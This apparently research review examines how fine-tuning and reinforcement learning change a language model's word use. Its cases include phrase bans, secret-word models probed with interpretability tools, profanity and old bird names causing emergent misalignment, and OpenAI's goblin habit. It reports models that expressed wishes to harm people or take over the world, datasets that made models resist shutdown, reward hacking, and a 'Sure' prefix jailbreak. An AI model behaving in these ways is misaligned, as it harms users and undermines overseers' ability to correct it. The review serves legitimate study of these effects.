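The method also worked on Mistral Small, reducing its use of 1,000 banned phrases by 89.5%. Llama 3.3 70B was more prone to repetition after training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its output matrix, which reduced its use of banned phrases by 66.4%.

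### Secret words

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) wanted to test ways of finding information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its output. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an older Google model, to play a version of Taboo by giving hints about one secret noun each without ever writing it. The forbidden word in this version is the answer, not a clue as in the study by Candussio and colleagues.

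The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on conversations written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each conversation, the assistant gives hints about the secret word, and the user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The word never appears in the conversations or the prompt, so the model being trained has to infer it from the hints to continue them sensibly.

Cywiński and colleagues then looked for the secret word in the activations. One model's secret was "smile". While that model was writing a hint, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability between about layers 30 and 37, although the word never appeared in the text. In these models, the probability often peaked at small words such as "a" and "the", where a noun could follow.

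They turned this observation into an automatic search. For each token in the vocabulary, a program averages the logit-lens probability at layer 32 over the whole response. It then excludes the tokens the model wrote and returns those with the highest averages. A second search uses a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the same layer. It ranks the features by their average strength over the response and looks up which word each one stands for. The feature for "smile" was 9936, which responded strongly at several points in the hint.

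| Gemma 2 9B, 20 secret words | Logit lens | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Word ranked first for at least one of ten prompts | 35% | 35% |
| Word in top five for at least one of ten prompts | 75% | 55% |
| Word ranked first, average over all prompts | 16.5% | 12% |
| Word in top five, average over all prompts | 35% | 35% |

With five guesses for each of ten responses, the logit lens found the word in 15 of the 20 models. It isn't a reliable detector, so a failure to find the word is only weak evidence that the concept is missing. The models gave relevant hints, so they must have represented the concept, perhaps at another layer or in a form that these tools don't detect.

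These successes might be inflated, however, because training only on conversations about one word could leave traces of it throughout the model, including places where an ordinary model wouldn't represent it. A later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), reports that this happened in an earlier draft and made the interpretability tools unrealistically effective. The researchers retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-word conversation, using the words "gold", "moon" and "flag".

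A smaller model, the auditor, read one hint and made one guess at the secret. It was right 42.1% of the time from the hint alone, 84.0% when it also saw the top tokens from the logit lens, and 84.7% when it saw tokens from the sparse autoencoder instead. In a control, the tokens came from the original Gemma, before it had learned any secret. The auditor's success then fell to 19.4% with the logit lens and 8.9% with the autoencoder. The useful information therefore came from what fine-tuning had added.

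When the user instead demanded the secret directly, the model usually refused, and the auditor guessed right 1.1% of the time from the response alone, 4.1% with the logit lens and 2.9% with the autoencoder. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving the word. The hints showed that the concept was still in the weights, but it was mostly absent from the activations when the model didn't need it to answer.

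### Neighbours of the secret word

A trained ban can also show up in the scores of related words. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run a model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, and compare the logits of every token *v* after each piece of text *x*:

$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

The method records the tokens whose logits have risen most at each position, then counts how often each token makes the list. The recommended settings use the 100 largest increases at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The method needs only the logits, not activations.

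In a model trained to hint at "smile", "selfies" and "photographers" were among the largest increases at 51.8% of positions, "emojis" at 42.7% and "photos" at 32.7%. Training had made the model more likely to write about things connected with smiling, even in text unrelated to the game, but "smile" itself was not among the 20 most frequent tokens.

Kocher and colleagues describe the model as actively suppressing the word. But the list records only increases, so "smile" may have fallen, stayed where it was or risen less than the others. Most of the remaining top tokens were words joined to a dash, a habit the model probably learned from the Gemini-written conversations used to fine-tune it.

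The two tests differ a lot in sensitivity, which may explain why these words spread into unrelated text even though the secret is hard to detect when the model refuses. The auditor had one response to work with, while Diff Mining can add up small shifts over 30,000 positions. Kocher and colleagues also used the kind of model from the first paper, whose training appears from its description to have included only the game. When they diluted the training data of a different model, which had learned false facts about baking cakes, the topic became harder to detect.

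### Does the task need the concept?

The concept survives in the secret-word models, as it almost had to, because a model can't give good hints about smiling without representing smiling in some way. Training rewarded the model for strengthening the concept and never called for the word itself. The result proves that a model can use a concept while reliably avoiding its name, but not that every trained ban leaves the concept intact.

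Antislop's training doesn't require the model to keep representing an expression it has learned to avoid. "Nadia" works as well as "Elara" in a fairy tale, and the loss would be just as low if the model forgot the name "Elara" entirely. For an expression with more content, such as "whispered", the alternatives might be "murmured", which keeps the meaning, or "said", which doesn't. The loss doesn't reward the model for still representing a quiet voice or for forgetting it.

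Paech and colleagues tested whether a model could still write a banned phrase by prompting it for a story that used the phrase exactly three times. They report that their methods allowed the phrase when the prompt required it. This makes complete erasure unlikely. But the phrase was in the prompt, so the model could copy it without representing much of what it means.

Research on toxic language comes closer to an answer, since a polite reply doesn't need the concept of an insult. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after DPO training against toxic output. The researchers had identified sets of weights that push the model towards toxic words. DPO barely changed these or any other weights. Every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means they point in the same direction). Many tiny changes together made the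 model avoid toxic output, and the researchers could still use the weights that promote toxic words to bring it back.

However, those weights could remain without being active in a polite conversation, much as the secret word stayed in the weights while the model refused to reveal it. The earlier work suggested that training mainly dampens a few toxic neurons, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports experiments on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which indicate that this explanation is incomplete. So there is fair evidence that training can leave an unwanted ability in the weights, but less evidence about whether the concept is active when the model would have used the word.

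### A test on an Antislop model

We can answer a small part of this from how Paech and colleagues trained their models. In Gemma, they changed only the output matrix and the feed-forward networks in the last five layers. (Late feed-forward networks also pushed the forbidden word up in the model that Rana studied.) Given the same text, every activation before those five layers is therefore identical to the original model's. In Llama, they changed only the output matrix, so all the activations are identical. The ban in Llama reaches no further into the computation than a mask does, although it is stored in the weights.

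Gemma's early layers were frozen during training, so training could not have removed the concept from them, and finding it intact there would prove nothing about trained bans in general. A more informative test needs a model in which every layer could change. The published configuration lets a developer turn off the freezing, so someone could train a second copy that way with the same ban list and the same examples.

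The test should use a word with some content, not a name like "Elara", which has little meaning to lose. "Whispered" is a better choice because about two thirds of the 67 models overuse it and there are many other ways to describe a quiet voice. The researcher would collect unfinished texts that the original model is about to continue with "whispered" and run both models on the same texts. If each model wrote its own text instead, the activations would differ just because the words differed.

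At every layer, the researcher would then compare the logit-lens reading for "whispered" with the strength of features that respond to quiet speech. To identify those features, the researcher would use examples of quiet speech that contain no banned words. The logit lens has to use the original output matrix for both models, because with the retrained matrix the reading for "whispered" could fall even if the activations were the same. An autoencoder trained only on the original model may fit the altered activations badly, so it would be safer to use a crosscoder, the tool that Troitskii and colleagues used to find features shared by two models. Repeating the measurements with equally common words that aren't on the list would show how much training changes activations in general.

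If the reading for "whispered" falls while the features for quiet speech stay as strong, the training has removed the word but kept the concept. If those features also weaken, and by more than the features for the comparison words, the training has affected the concept too. To check that the features influence the output, the researcher would also have to suppress them and see whether the replacement text still conveys quiet speech.

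Part of this is possible without new training. Samuel Paech has released a trained version of Gemma 3 12B, listed by the hosting service Featherless as *gemma-3-12b-it-antislop* (2025). It dates from June 2025, four months before the paper, so a researcher would first need to compare its weights with the original's to see which layers had changed. If only the last five did, the researcher could use it to test whether the concept is lost at the end of the computation, just before the model chooses a word. This wouldn't test what happens when training can change the layers where the concept first forms.

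## Fine-tuning on rewritten text: swear words and old bird names

Unlike Antislop's training, ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains on whole answers and doesn't limit what else changes in the model. The model may also learn whatever usually goes with the new vocabulary, such as the attitudes of people who talk that way.

In 2025, the paper *Emergent Misalignment* reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code also changed its answers in unrelated conversations. Some of those answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Insecure code is harmful in itself, so this result can't show how changing vocabulary affects a model. Two later experiments test this more directly, one with swear words and the other with outdated names for birds.

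### Swear words in encyclopedia answers

For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), the pseudonymous forum author megasilverfist had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, write about topics from random Wikipedia article titles. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then reviewed each rewrite and rejected any that insulted the reader, disparaged a group of people or added speculation. About 2,000 rewrites remained.

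The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the rewrites and another on the original answers. The second copy was a control, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Its training data didn't exactly match the first copy's, since it included original answers whose rewrites had failed the review. Both copies then answered open-ended questions from *Emergent Misalignment*, such as what they would ask for if they had one wish.

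A language model scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned). In a trial with 200 answers, this judge gave low scores to profane answers that the author considered harmless. For example, when a user wrote just "hey I feel bored", the fine-tuned model replied with a vulgar but enthusiastic description of the Svalbard seed vault, and the judge gave the reply a 10. The author switched to another judge and explicitly instructed it not to count profanity as misalignment, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

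The author therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were selfish without malice. The other 63, or 84%, were neither. The control model gave no malicious answers. The scores did little to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. In one answer to the wish question, the model wished for the complete FBI file on the rock band The Doors, and in another it wanted help tracking down a woman who had left. Both scored 0, though only the second describes something harmful.

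Ten malicious answers against none is weak evidence that the swearing did some harm. It comes from one author's forum post about one small model, and the author had family members check only 10 of the 75 ratings. The ratings couldn't be blind, because the swearing shows which model wrote an answer. The count also covers only the worst-rated answers, so it doesn't give a rate for all of them. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another informal forum post, describes broad effects from training a model to bring up excrement, which appeared on the author's first attempt.

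The harmless answers had changed too. Many were gruff or impatient, and when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage. megasilverfist concluded that all the answers fit the type of person who swears a lot. Such people vary a great deal, so that conclusion is easy to reach after reading the answers. The fine-tuned model's insults to users are more telling, because the review had rejected rewrites that were hostile to the reader. The model had apparently acquired an attitude that was rare or absent in its training examples.

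The answers don't show a consistent new self-conception. In one, the model wrote that it wished for a body so that it could see the things it had been trained on, which is how an AI might describe itself. In the answer about the woman, it wrote as someone with a human past. The author didn't count such self-descriptions or compare them with the control's, so it isn't clear whether the swearing made either kind more common.

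### Old bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 208 examples. In each one, the user asks for a bird species and the answer is a 19th-century name that is no longer used. They used LoRA and trained on the full set of examples three times.

Afterwards, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

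In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that used to be in Germany but are now in Poland or Czechia. That model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. The bird names and the city names led to different times and places, which would not have happened if training on unusual names simply confused the model about dates.

Betley and colleagues repeated selected experiments on open models, so the effect isn't peculiar to GPT-4.1. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show that many other datasets can produce similar effects. They used automated searches to find small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would cause one of eight unrelated behaviours after fine-tuning. One of the eight was acting like a person from the 19th century or another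 historical period. The searches avoided words that would reveal the target behaviour, such as "Victorian".

They used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to find more than 500 datasets of about 150 examples each for this target. When they fine-tuned five other models on the same data, 85% of the datasets had the effect in all five. The test had 81 questions, including what year it is, where people buy their food and whether the model is a chatbot, so it partly measures how the model describes itself.

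However, a dataset could qualify if as few as three of the 81 answers showed some sign of the behaviour, which the Qwen model never showed before fine-tuning. Some datasets in the whole collection had no effect when the researchers trained on them again. Because the researchers searched for datasets with side effects, the results don't show how often ordinary training data has them.

### The persona explanation

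A popular explanation for these results is that fine-tuning changes which kind of speaker the model imitates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and say that others had the idea first.

The argument begins with a model's original training on text by many people. To predict what comes next, the model has to learn how different speakers write and what they tend to believe. Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean any speaker the model can imitate, whether a real person, a fictional character or an AI system.

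Further training then turns the model into an assistant. According to the persona selection model, this training selects and refines one of the personas the model has already learned. The result is still a mixture of possible personas, and the conversation influences which one appears.

The next premise is that every training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Training on an answer to a question strengthens the personas that would probably give that answer and weakens the others. Someone who answers with 19th-century bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century, and someone who swears while explaining Wikipedia topics is more likely to be rude.

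Finally, the model takes on the persona's other traits, because they appeared together in the original text. This is how fine-tuning on answers about birds could affect its answers about US states.

Betley and colleagues express the bird case in terms of Bayesian probability. Let *D* be the training examples, *M* a modern assistant, *C* a speaker who is in the 19th century on every subject, and *B* a speaker who is in the 19th century only when the subject is birds. Then

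$$P(D \mid C) \gg P(D \mid M), \qquad P(D \mid B) = P(D \mid C)$$

If each old name were only ten times as likely to come from *C* as from *M*, 208 independent examples would favour *C* by a factor of $10^{208}$. That is enough to overcome practically any initial preference for *M*. But the examples can't distinguish *C* from *B*, because both would give the same answers:

$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(B)}$$

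So the outcome depends on which speaker was more plausible before fine-tuning. The original training text includes writing by many people from the 19th century, and presumably none by anyone who writes like them only when naming birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learns *C* more easily. They stress that they came up with this explanation after the fact, and that neural networks match Bayesian reasoning only very approximately.

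The paper uses "persona" loosely, for any set of behaviours based on the assumption that it is the 19th century. A model could represent the date as 1880 without representing itself as a Victorian. The answers about states and the telegraph show a change in how the model represents the world. They would show a change in how it represents itself only if it also described itself differently.

### Evidence for the premises

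A control in *Emergent Misalignment* is the best evidence that an example's implications matter. In the control's training data, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason. The resulting model learned to write insecure code but showed no misalignment in the main tests. The persona explanation predicts this, because someone who writes insecure code on request isn't necessarily malicious.

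Marks and colleagues also cite OpenAI research on the internal workings of GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that was more active in these models and that also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The fine-tuning therefore seems to have drawn on something the models had already learned about such characters.

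Training on a narrow subject can change a model's answers on subjects well beyond it. Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli dishes and found that it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features related to Israel in general became more active, but features for Israeli food didn't. A broad association with Israel could explain this about as well as an Israeli persona could, so internal changes of this kind don't always require a persona.

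The claim that broad changes are easier to learn than narrow ones has some support too. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment with malicious medical advice in which a model that was harmful only about medicine needed larger weight changes than a generally harmful one to do equally well on the training examples. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that LoRA adds to the problem because its small added matrices have little capacity to learn a special case. However, when Cundy varied the matrices' rank, which sets their size, from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around 50 rather than at the smallest rank, perhaps because the smallest matrices couldn't learn the task well enough to have much effect.

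The Bayesian version also implies a remedy, which is to include modern answers to other questions in the training data. *B* predicts those answers and *C* doesn't, so the narrow change becomes the better explanation. In a similar experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts that together fit Hitler's biography, and it began to behave like Hitler. When they gave those examples distinctive formatting and added enough ordinary examples to make up 97% of the data, the model behaved that way only when the formatting was present. A developer fine-tuning a model to drop a word could likewise mix in unchanged answers from contexts where the word is allowed.

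### Words that steer the words after them

A simpler possible explanation for the profanity results is that fine-tuning made swear words more likely and changed nothing else. Even the control model might continue a crude opening with a rude remark, because rude remarks often follow such openings in its training text.

This explanation can be stated exactly. Take any two tokens *u* and *v* that are not part of a swear word. If fine-tuning changed only the probability of swearing, their relative probability after the same text should be the same in both models:

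$$\frac{p_{\text{profane}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{profane}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{p_{\text{control}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{control}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Whole answers could still differ greatly, because the two models would soon be continuing different text.

This explanation is much less plausible for the bird names. Neither a question about the number of US states nor the answer "38" contains a bird name. The model might start its answer with old-fashioned phrasing that makes an old number more likely, but that would mean training on bird names had already changed more than the names themselves.

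Swear words, by contrast, appear throughout the profane model's answers. *megasilverfist's Shortform* (2025), a collection of short forum notes, describes a planned test of how much of the change they cause. The test cuts off each of the profane model's answers after the first swear word and has a model without the profanity training write the rest. If those completions are as rude and occasionally malicious as the originals, the swear words are enough to produce the attitude. If they are polite, the fine-tuned weights must contribute something more.

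A reverse test is also needed, in which a researcher gives the profane model a clean opening written by the control and scores only the text before the next swear word. The simple explanation predicts that this text will score the same as the control's own continuation, whereas a lasting change in the weights should already make the scores differ. Comparing the two models' logits on the same clean text, as in Diff Mining, would test the equation directly. The control is the right baseline because it has also learned to write about encyclopedia topics.

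Even a clear result wouldn't entirely settle whether the model imitates a persona. According to Marks and colleagues, the beginning of a reply also influences which persona the model continues with. Their example is attacks that force a reply to open with "Sure", after which the model tends to keep complying. A swear word might select a rude speaker in the same way. The test can show whether the change depends on the swear words in the text or is present in the weights without them. If it depends on the words, masking them should remove most of the rudeness too; otherwise, the model would still be rude in clean language.

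### A kind of malice, or something else?

In later notes, megasilverfist found that fine-tuning on profane text had shifted the activations in a different direction than fine-tuning on harmful material had. This fits the hand count, in which most of the low-rated answers were crude but not malicious. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, extends the comparison to models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice. But most of the models came from a single training run, and a commenter warned that runs with different random starting points can vary significantly.

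The difference in direction may also depend more on the format of the training data than on the speaker. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful medical advice and harmful financial advice shifted a model called Olmo in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77). The similarity between the shifts from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, although both datasets are harmful. The profane answers were encyclopedia entries, so they differed from the advice datasets in format as well as tone.

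Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation more generally. In their view, a fine-tuned model behaves badly mainly on prompts that resemble its training data. They tested this with 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them. They then measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that average:

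$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \bar{h}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt *x* and $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is the average. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

If training had switched the model to an evil character, distance shouldn't matter so much. When Li and colleagues told four models in the system prompt to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, but the models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. So in one of the four models, a character assigned by prompt followed the same pattern.

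The results are good evidence against a complete switch of character, but they don't rule out the version that Marks and colleagues propose, in which the model retains a mixture of personas and the prompt affects which one appears. Prompts that resemble the training data could bring out the new persona more strongly. The experiments also used harmful data, so it isn't known whether distance predicts the spread of swearing or of 19th-century answers. "Name a bird species" and a question about the number of states are short factual questions, and may well be close together in the activations.

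### Adding words and removing them

Both experiments added conspicuous words to a model's output, whereas a ban removes words. In the persona explanation, a missing word usually provides less evidence about the speaker than an unusual word does. Suppose a foul-mouthed speaker uses a certain swear word in half of all answers and an ordinary speaker uses it in one out of 1,000. The foul-mouthed speaker is then 500 times as likely to give an answer with the word, while the ordinary speaker is only about twice as likely to give an answer without it.

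Absence can still add up over a large dataset. If a speaker uses a word in a proportion *r* of answers, the probability of *n* independent answers without it is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a word appears in 5% of ordinary answers, the probability that 2,000 of them all lack it is about $10^{-45}$. By the reasoning Betley and colleagues apply to bird names, 2,000 training answers without the word would be overwhelming evidence that the speaker avoids it.

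But it wouldn't indicate why. Everyone who never uses the word has $r = 0$, so the formula gives 1 for all of them and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A ban should therefore shift the persona only if people who avoid the word differ in other ways from people who use it. People who never write "Elara" probably have little else in common, but people who never swear may be more formal or more religious, and a model that learned not to swear might pick up some of those traits.

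Rewriting also replaces the removed word with other words. If "a bad idea" becomes "suboptimal", the training data gains a word that suggests a certain kind of speaker. The secret-word models avoided their noun, but they were trained on conversations written for a guessing game, so we can't tell from them what a missing word does by itself. A model that paraphrases thousands of answers to remove a word may also leave traces of its own style in them.

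Ye and colleagues tested a method in which such traces can matter even when the obvious words are gone. They used a system prompt to give a teacher model a certain behaviour, then had it write short answers to general questions. A keyword filter and another model removed every answer that hinted at the behaviour. Models fine-tuned on some of the filtered datasets still picked up the behaviour. The method worked best for preferences, such as favouring a career in academia. So a developer who has another model rewrite training data can't assume that filtering out forbidden words removes everything the rewriting model might pass on.

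Reading the rewritten data isn't a reliable safeguard either. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of their datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviours. Two thirds of these datasets made the model resist being shut down, whatever behaviour the search had been aiming for. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning had made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it used to answer with disclaimers or standard refusals. A word ban might likewise change how a model talks about itself just because it involves fine-tuning.

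One possible precaution is inoculation prompting, which Marks and colleagues discuss. Developers change the training prompts to request the behaviour shown in the answers, as with the legitimate requests for insecure code. For a ban, the prompts could say "Avoid the word 'suboptimal'". The instruction would then explain the word's absence, which would be only weak evidence about the speaker. However, the model might learn to avoid the word only when a prompt tells it to.

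An experiment on removal would need at least three copies of a model. One would be trained on the original answers, another on paraphrases that keep the word, and the third on paraphrases that leave it out. The same model should write both sets of paraphrases, and all three training sets should cover the same topics and have the same number of examples. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of paraphrasing, and comparing the last two would show the added effect of removing the word. The test should include questions unlike the training prompts and questions about the model itself. The researcher should also train each copy several times, since side effects can appear in one run and not in the next.

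## Rewards and penalties on words: OpenAI's goblins and other cases

Reinforcement learning scores whole answers that the model itself writes, so a word can become common even if nobody put it in an example or asked for it. OpenAI discovered this when its models kept mentioning goblins.

### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. When OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

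The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

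The prompt's instruction to use playful language explains part of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

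OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were. The comparison also controls only for the task, so the answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways and may have scored higher for that reason. The result would be much the same either way, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise the score.

### How the habit spread

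The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that they also became more common in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

A uniform rise in the logit of "goblin" would have this effect. If training adds $\delta$ to a token's logit, its probability *p* becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 + p\,(e^{\delta} - 1)} \approx e^{\delta}\, p \quad \text{for small } p$$

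A $\delta$ of 2 multiplies a small probability by about 7. The word's probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 7 in 1,000 with the prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100,000 without it. A deeper change, such as a general preference for whimsical metaphors, could produce the same counts, and OpenAI published nothing about the model's activations.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the fine-tuned model learns to write about goblins too, and its answers may in turn become training data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

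GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026), one user reported that the model couldn't stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* describes chat logs in which "goblin" seemed to stand in for a word like "thingy". The increase fits the loop that OpenAI describes, but the company reports no experiment that isolates the loop's effect, such as training the same model with and without the creature examples.

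Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled version of the incident with two small open models. They fine-tuned copies on answers that included the word "goblin", each under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested every copy under its own prompt and others. A Llama model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under the others, so the habit mostly carried over to other prompts. After training under a prompt for a playful mentor, the rate was 61.9 points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was almost entirely limited to the training prompt.

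The playful mentor is the closer match to Nerdy, so OpenAI's case seems to need some further cause, possibly training history. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt and then trained it on goblins again under other prompts, the average gap dropped from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to use the word without a prompt. But the first stage also helped an unrelated habit spread: the gap for confirming a user's wrong solution dropped from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's models also go through many stages of training, but they are much larger and picked up the habit through rewards, not from examples.

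The same study gives some evidence of how deep such a habit goes. Zhao and colleagues replaced a trained model's activations at one layer with those of the untrained model and counted goblins again. The swap had the most effect in the middle layers. In the copies that showed the habit only with one prompt, the activations at the system prompt mattered, while in the helpful-assistant copy it was those at the tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn. Training had therefore done more in these models than raise the word's score at the last step. However, their training examples taught them to work the word into answers on any subject, which may take more planning than an occasional tic.

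### Three remedies and a deletable instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex's system prompt. As Gizmodo reported, the instruction appears twice and forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

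Removing the reward goes deepest, because later training no longer favours the words. Filtering keeps a new model from learning the habit from examples, but a reward that still favoured goblins could bring it back. Both affect only the weights of models trained afterwards. The instruction doesn't change GPT-5.5's weights, and anyone who uses Codex can remove it. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest.

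OpenAI gives no figure for the effect of any of these remedies. A caption attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's creature words to the retirement of Nerdy, but such a drop would be expected even without any change in the weights. Based on the shares above, mentions would fall by about two thirds if the people who had chosen Nerdy switched to other personalities and saw goblins at the usual rate there. A figure for the instruction would be particularly useful, because instructions fail most often when the model is already likely to use the word.

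### Taking points off for "wait"

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, deliberately used a reward to discourage certain words. Its Mellum 2 model has one version that reasons at length before answering and another, Instruct, that is supposed to answer directly. During an early run of reinforcement learning, Instruct began to reason in the middle of its answers, with lines such as "Wait, let me check online or think again." *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalising "wait", "actually", "hmm", "let me think" and similar markers stopped this.

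They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a positive factor that shrinks in three steps as the number of markers grows, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. If they had subtracted points for each marker instead, a correct answer with enough markers could have scored lower than a wrong answer without any.

The penalty probably has the most influence on problems the model can already solve. Training compares 16 answers to the same problem and discards the group if they all have the same reward, because equal rewards provide nothing to learn from. A group of 16 correct answers would normally be discarded, but the penalty can give them different rewards if they contain different numbers of markers, and training then acts mainly on that difference.

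Near the end of training, mathematics answers averaged 7.3 markers without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures imply that the penalty also shortened answers from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, removing much of the working around the markers. Shorter answers and the lower rate of markers contributed about equally to the twelvefold drop.

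Kojic and colleagues don't report what replaced the markers. The model could have stopped rechecking its work, or kept some of the checks and introduced them differently, as other models did when software blocked "wait". The finished Instruct model scored 41.7% on recent AIME competition problems, up from 29.9% before reinforcement learning, so it improved at mathematics while losing the words. It might have improved more without the penalty, but Kojic and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the run without it.

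### Penalties that follow the model's habits

A fixed list covers only habits that someone has already noticed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues add penalties during training as new habits appear. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to write short stories and, in a separate experiment, to reply to people in counselling. In both experiments, the main reward came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to score answers.

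Every five training steps, another language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for a fault that the reward model seems to favour, and describes it in a sentence or two. A judge model then checks each new answer against all the current descriptions. The reward for an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = r_{\text{RM}}(y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer has fault *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. When no sampled answer shows a fault any more, the program drops that penalty.

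Without penalties, a few habits became very common. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The share of reasoning traces that named the forum where the story prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model never scored those traces.

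The model trained with penalties scored higher at the end of training. A judge gave its counselling an average of 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.39 for the model trained without them, and its stories scored 60.8 out of 100, compared with 56.0. "Okay" still spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it.

Baldo and colleagues print replies from both models to the same four conversations. Three of the unpenalised model's replies start with "Okay". The penalised model's replies start with "That sounds lovely", "That makes a lot of sense", "Got it" and "I'm glad you have prayer". These still begin by acknowledging what the person said, and "Got it" is arguably the same kind of filler as "Okay".

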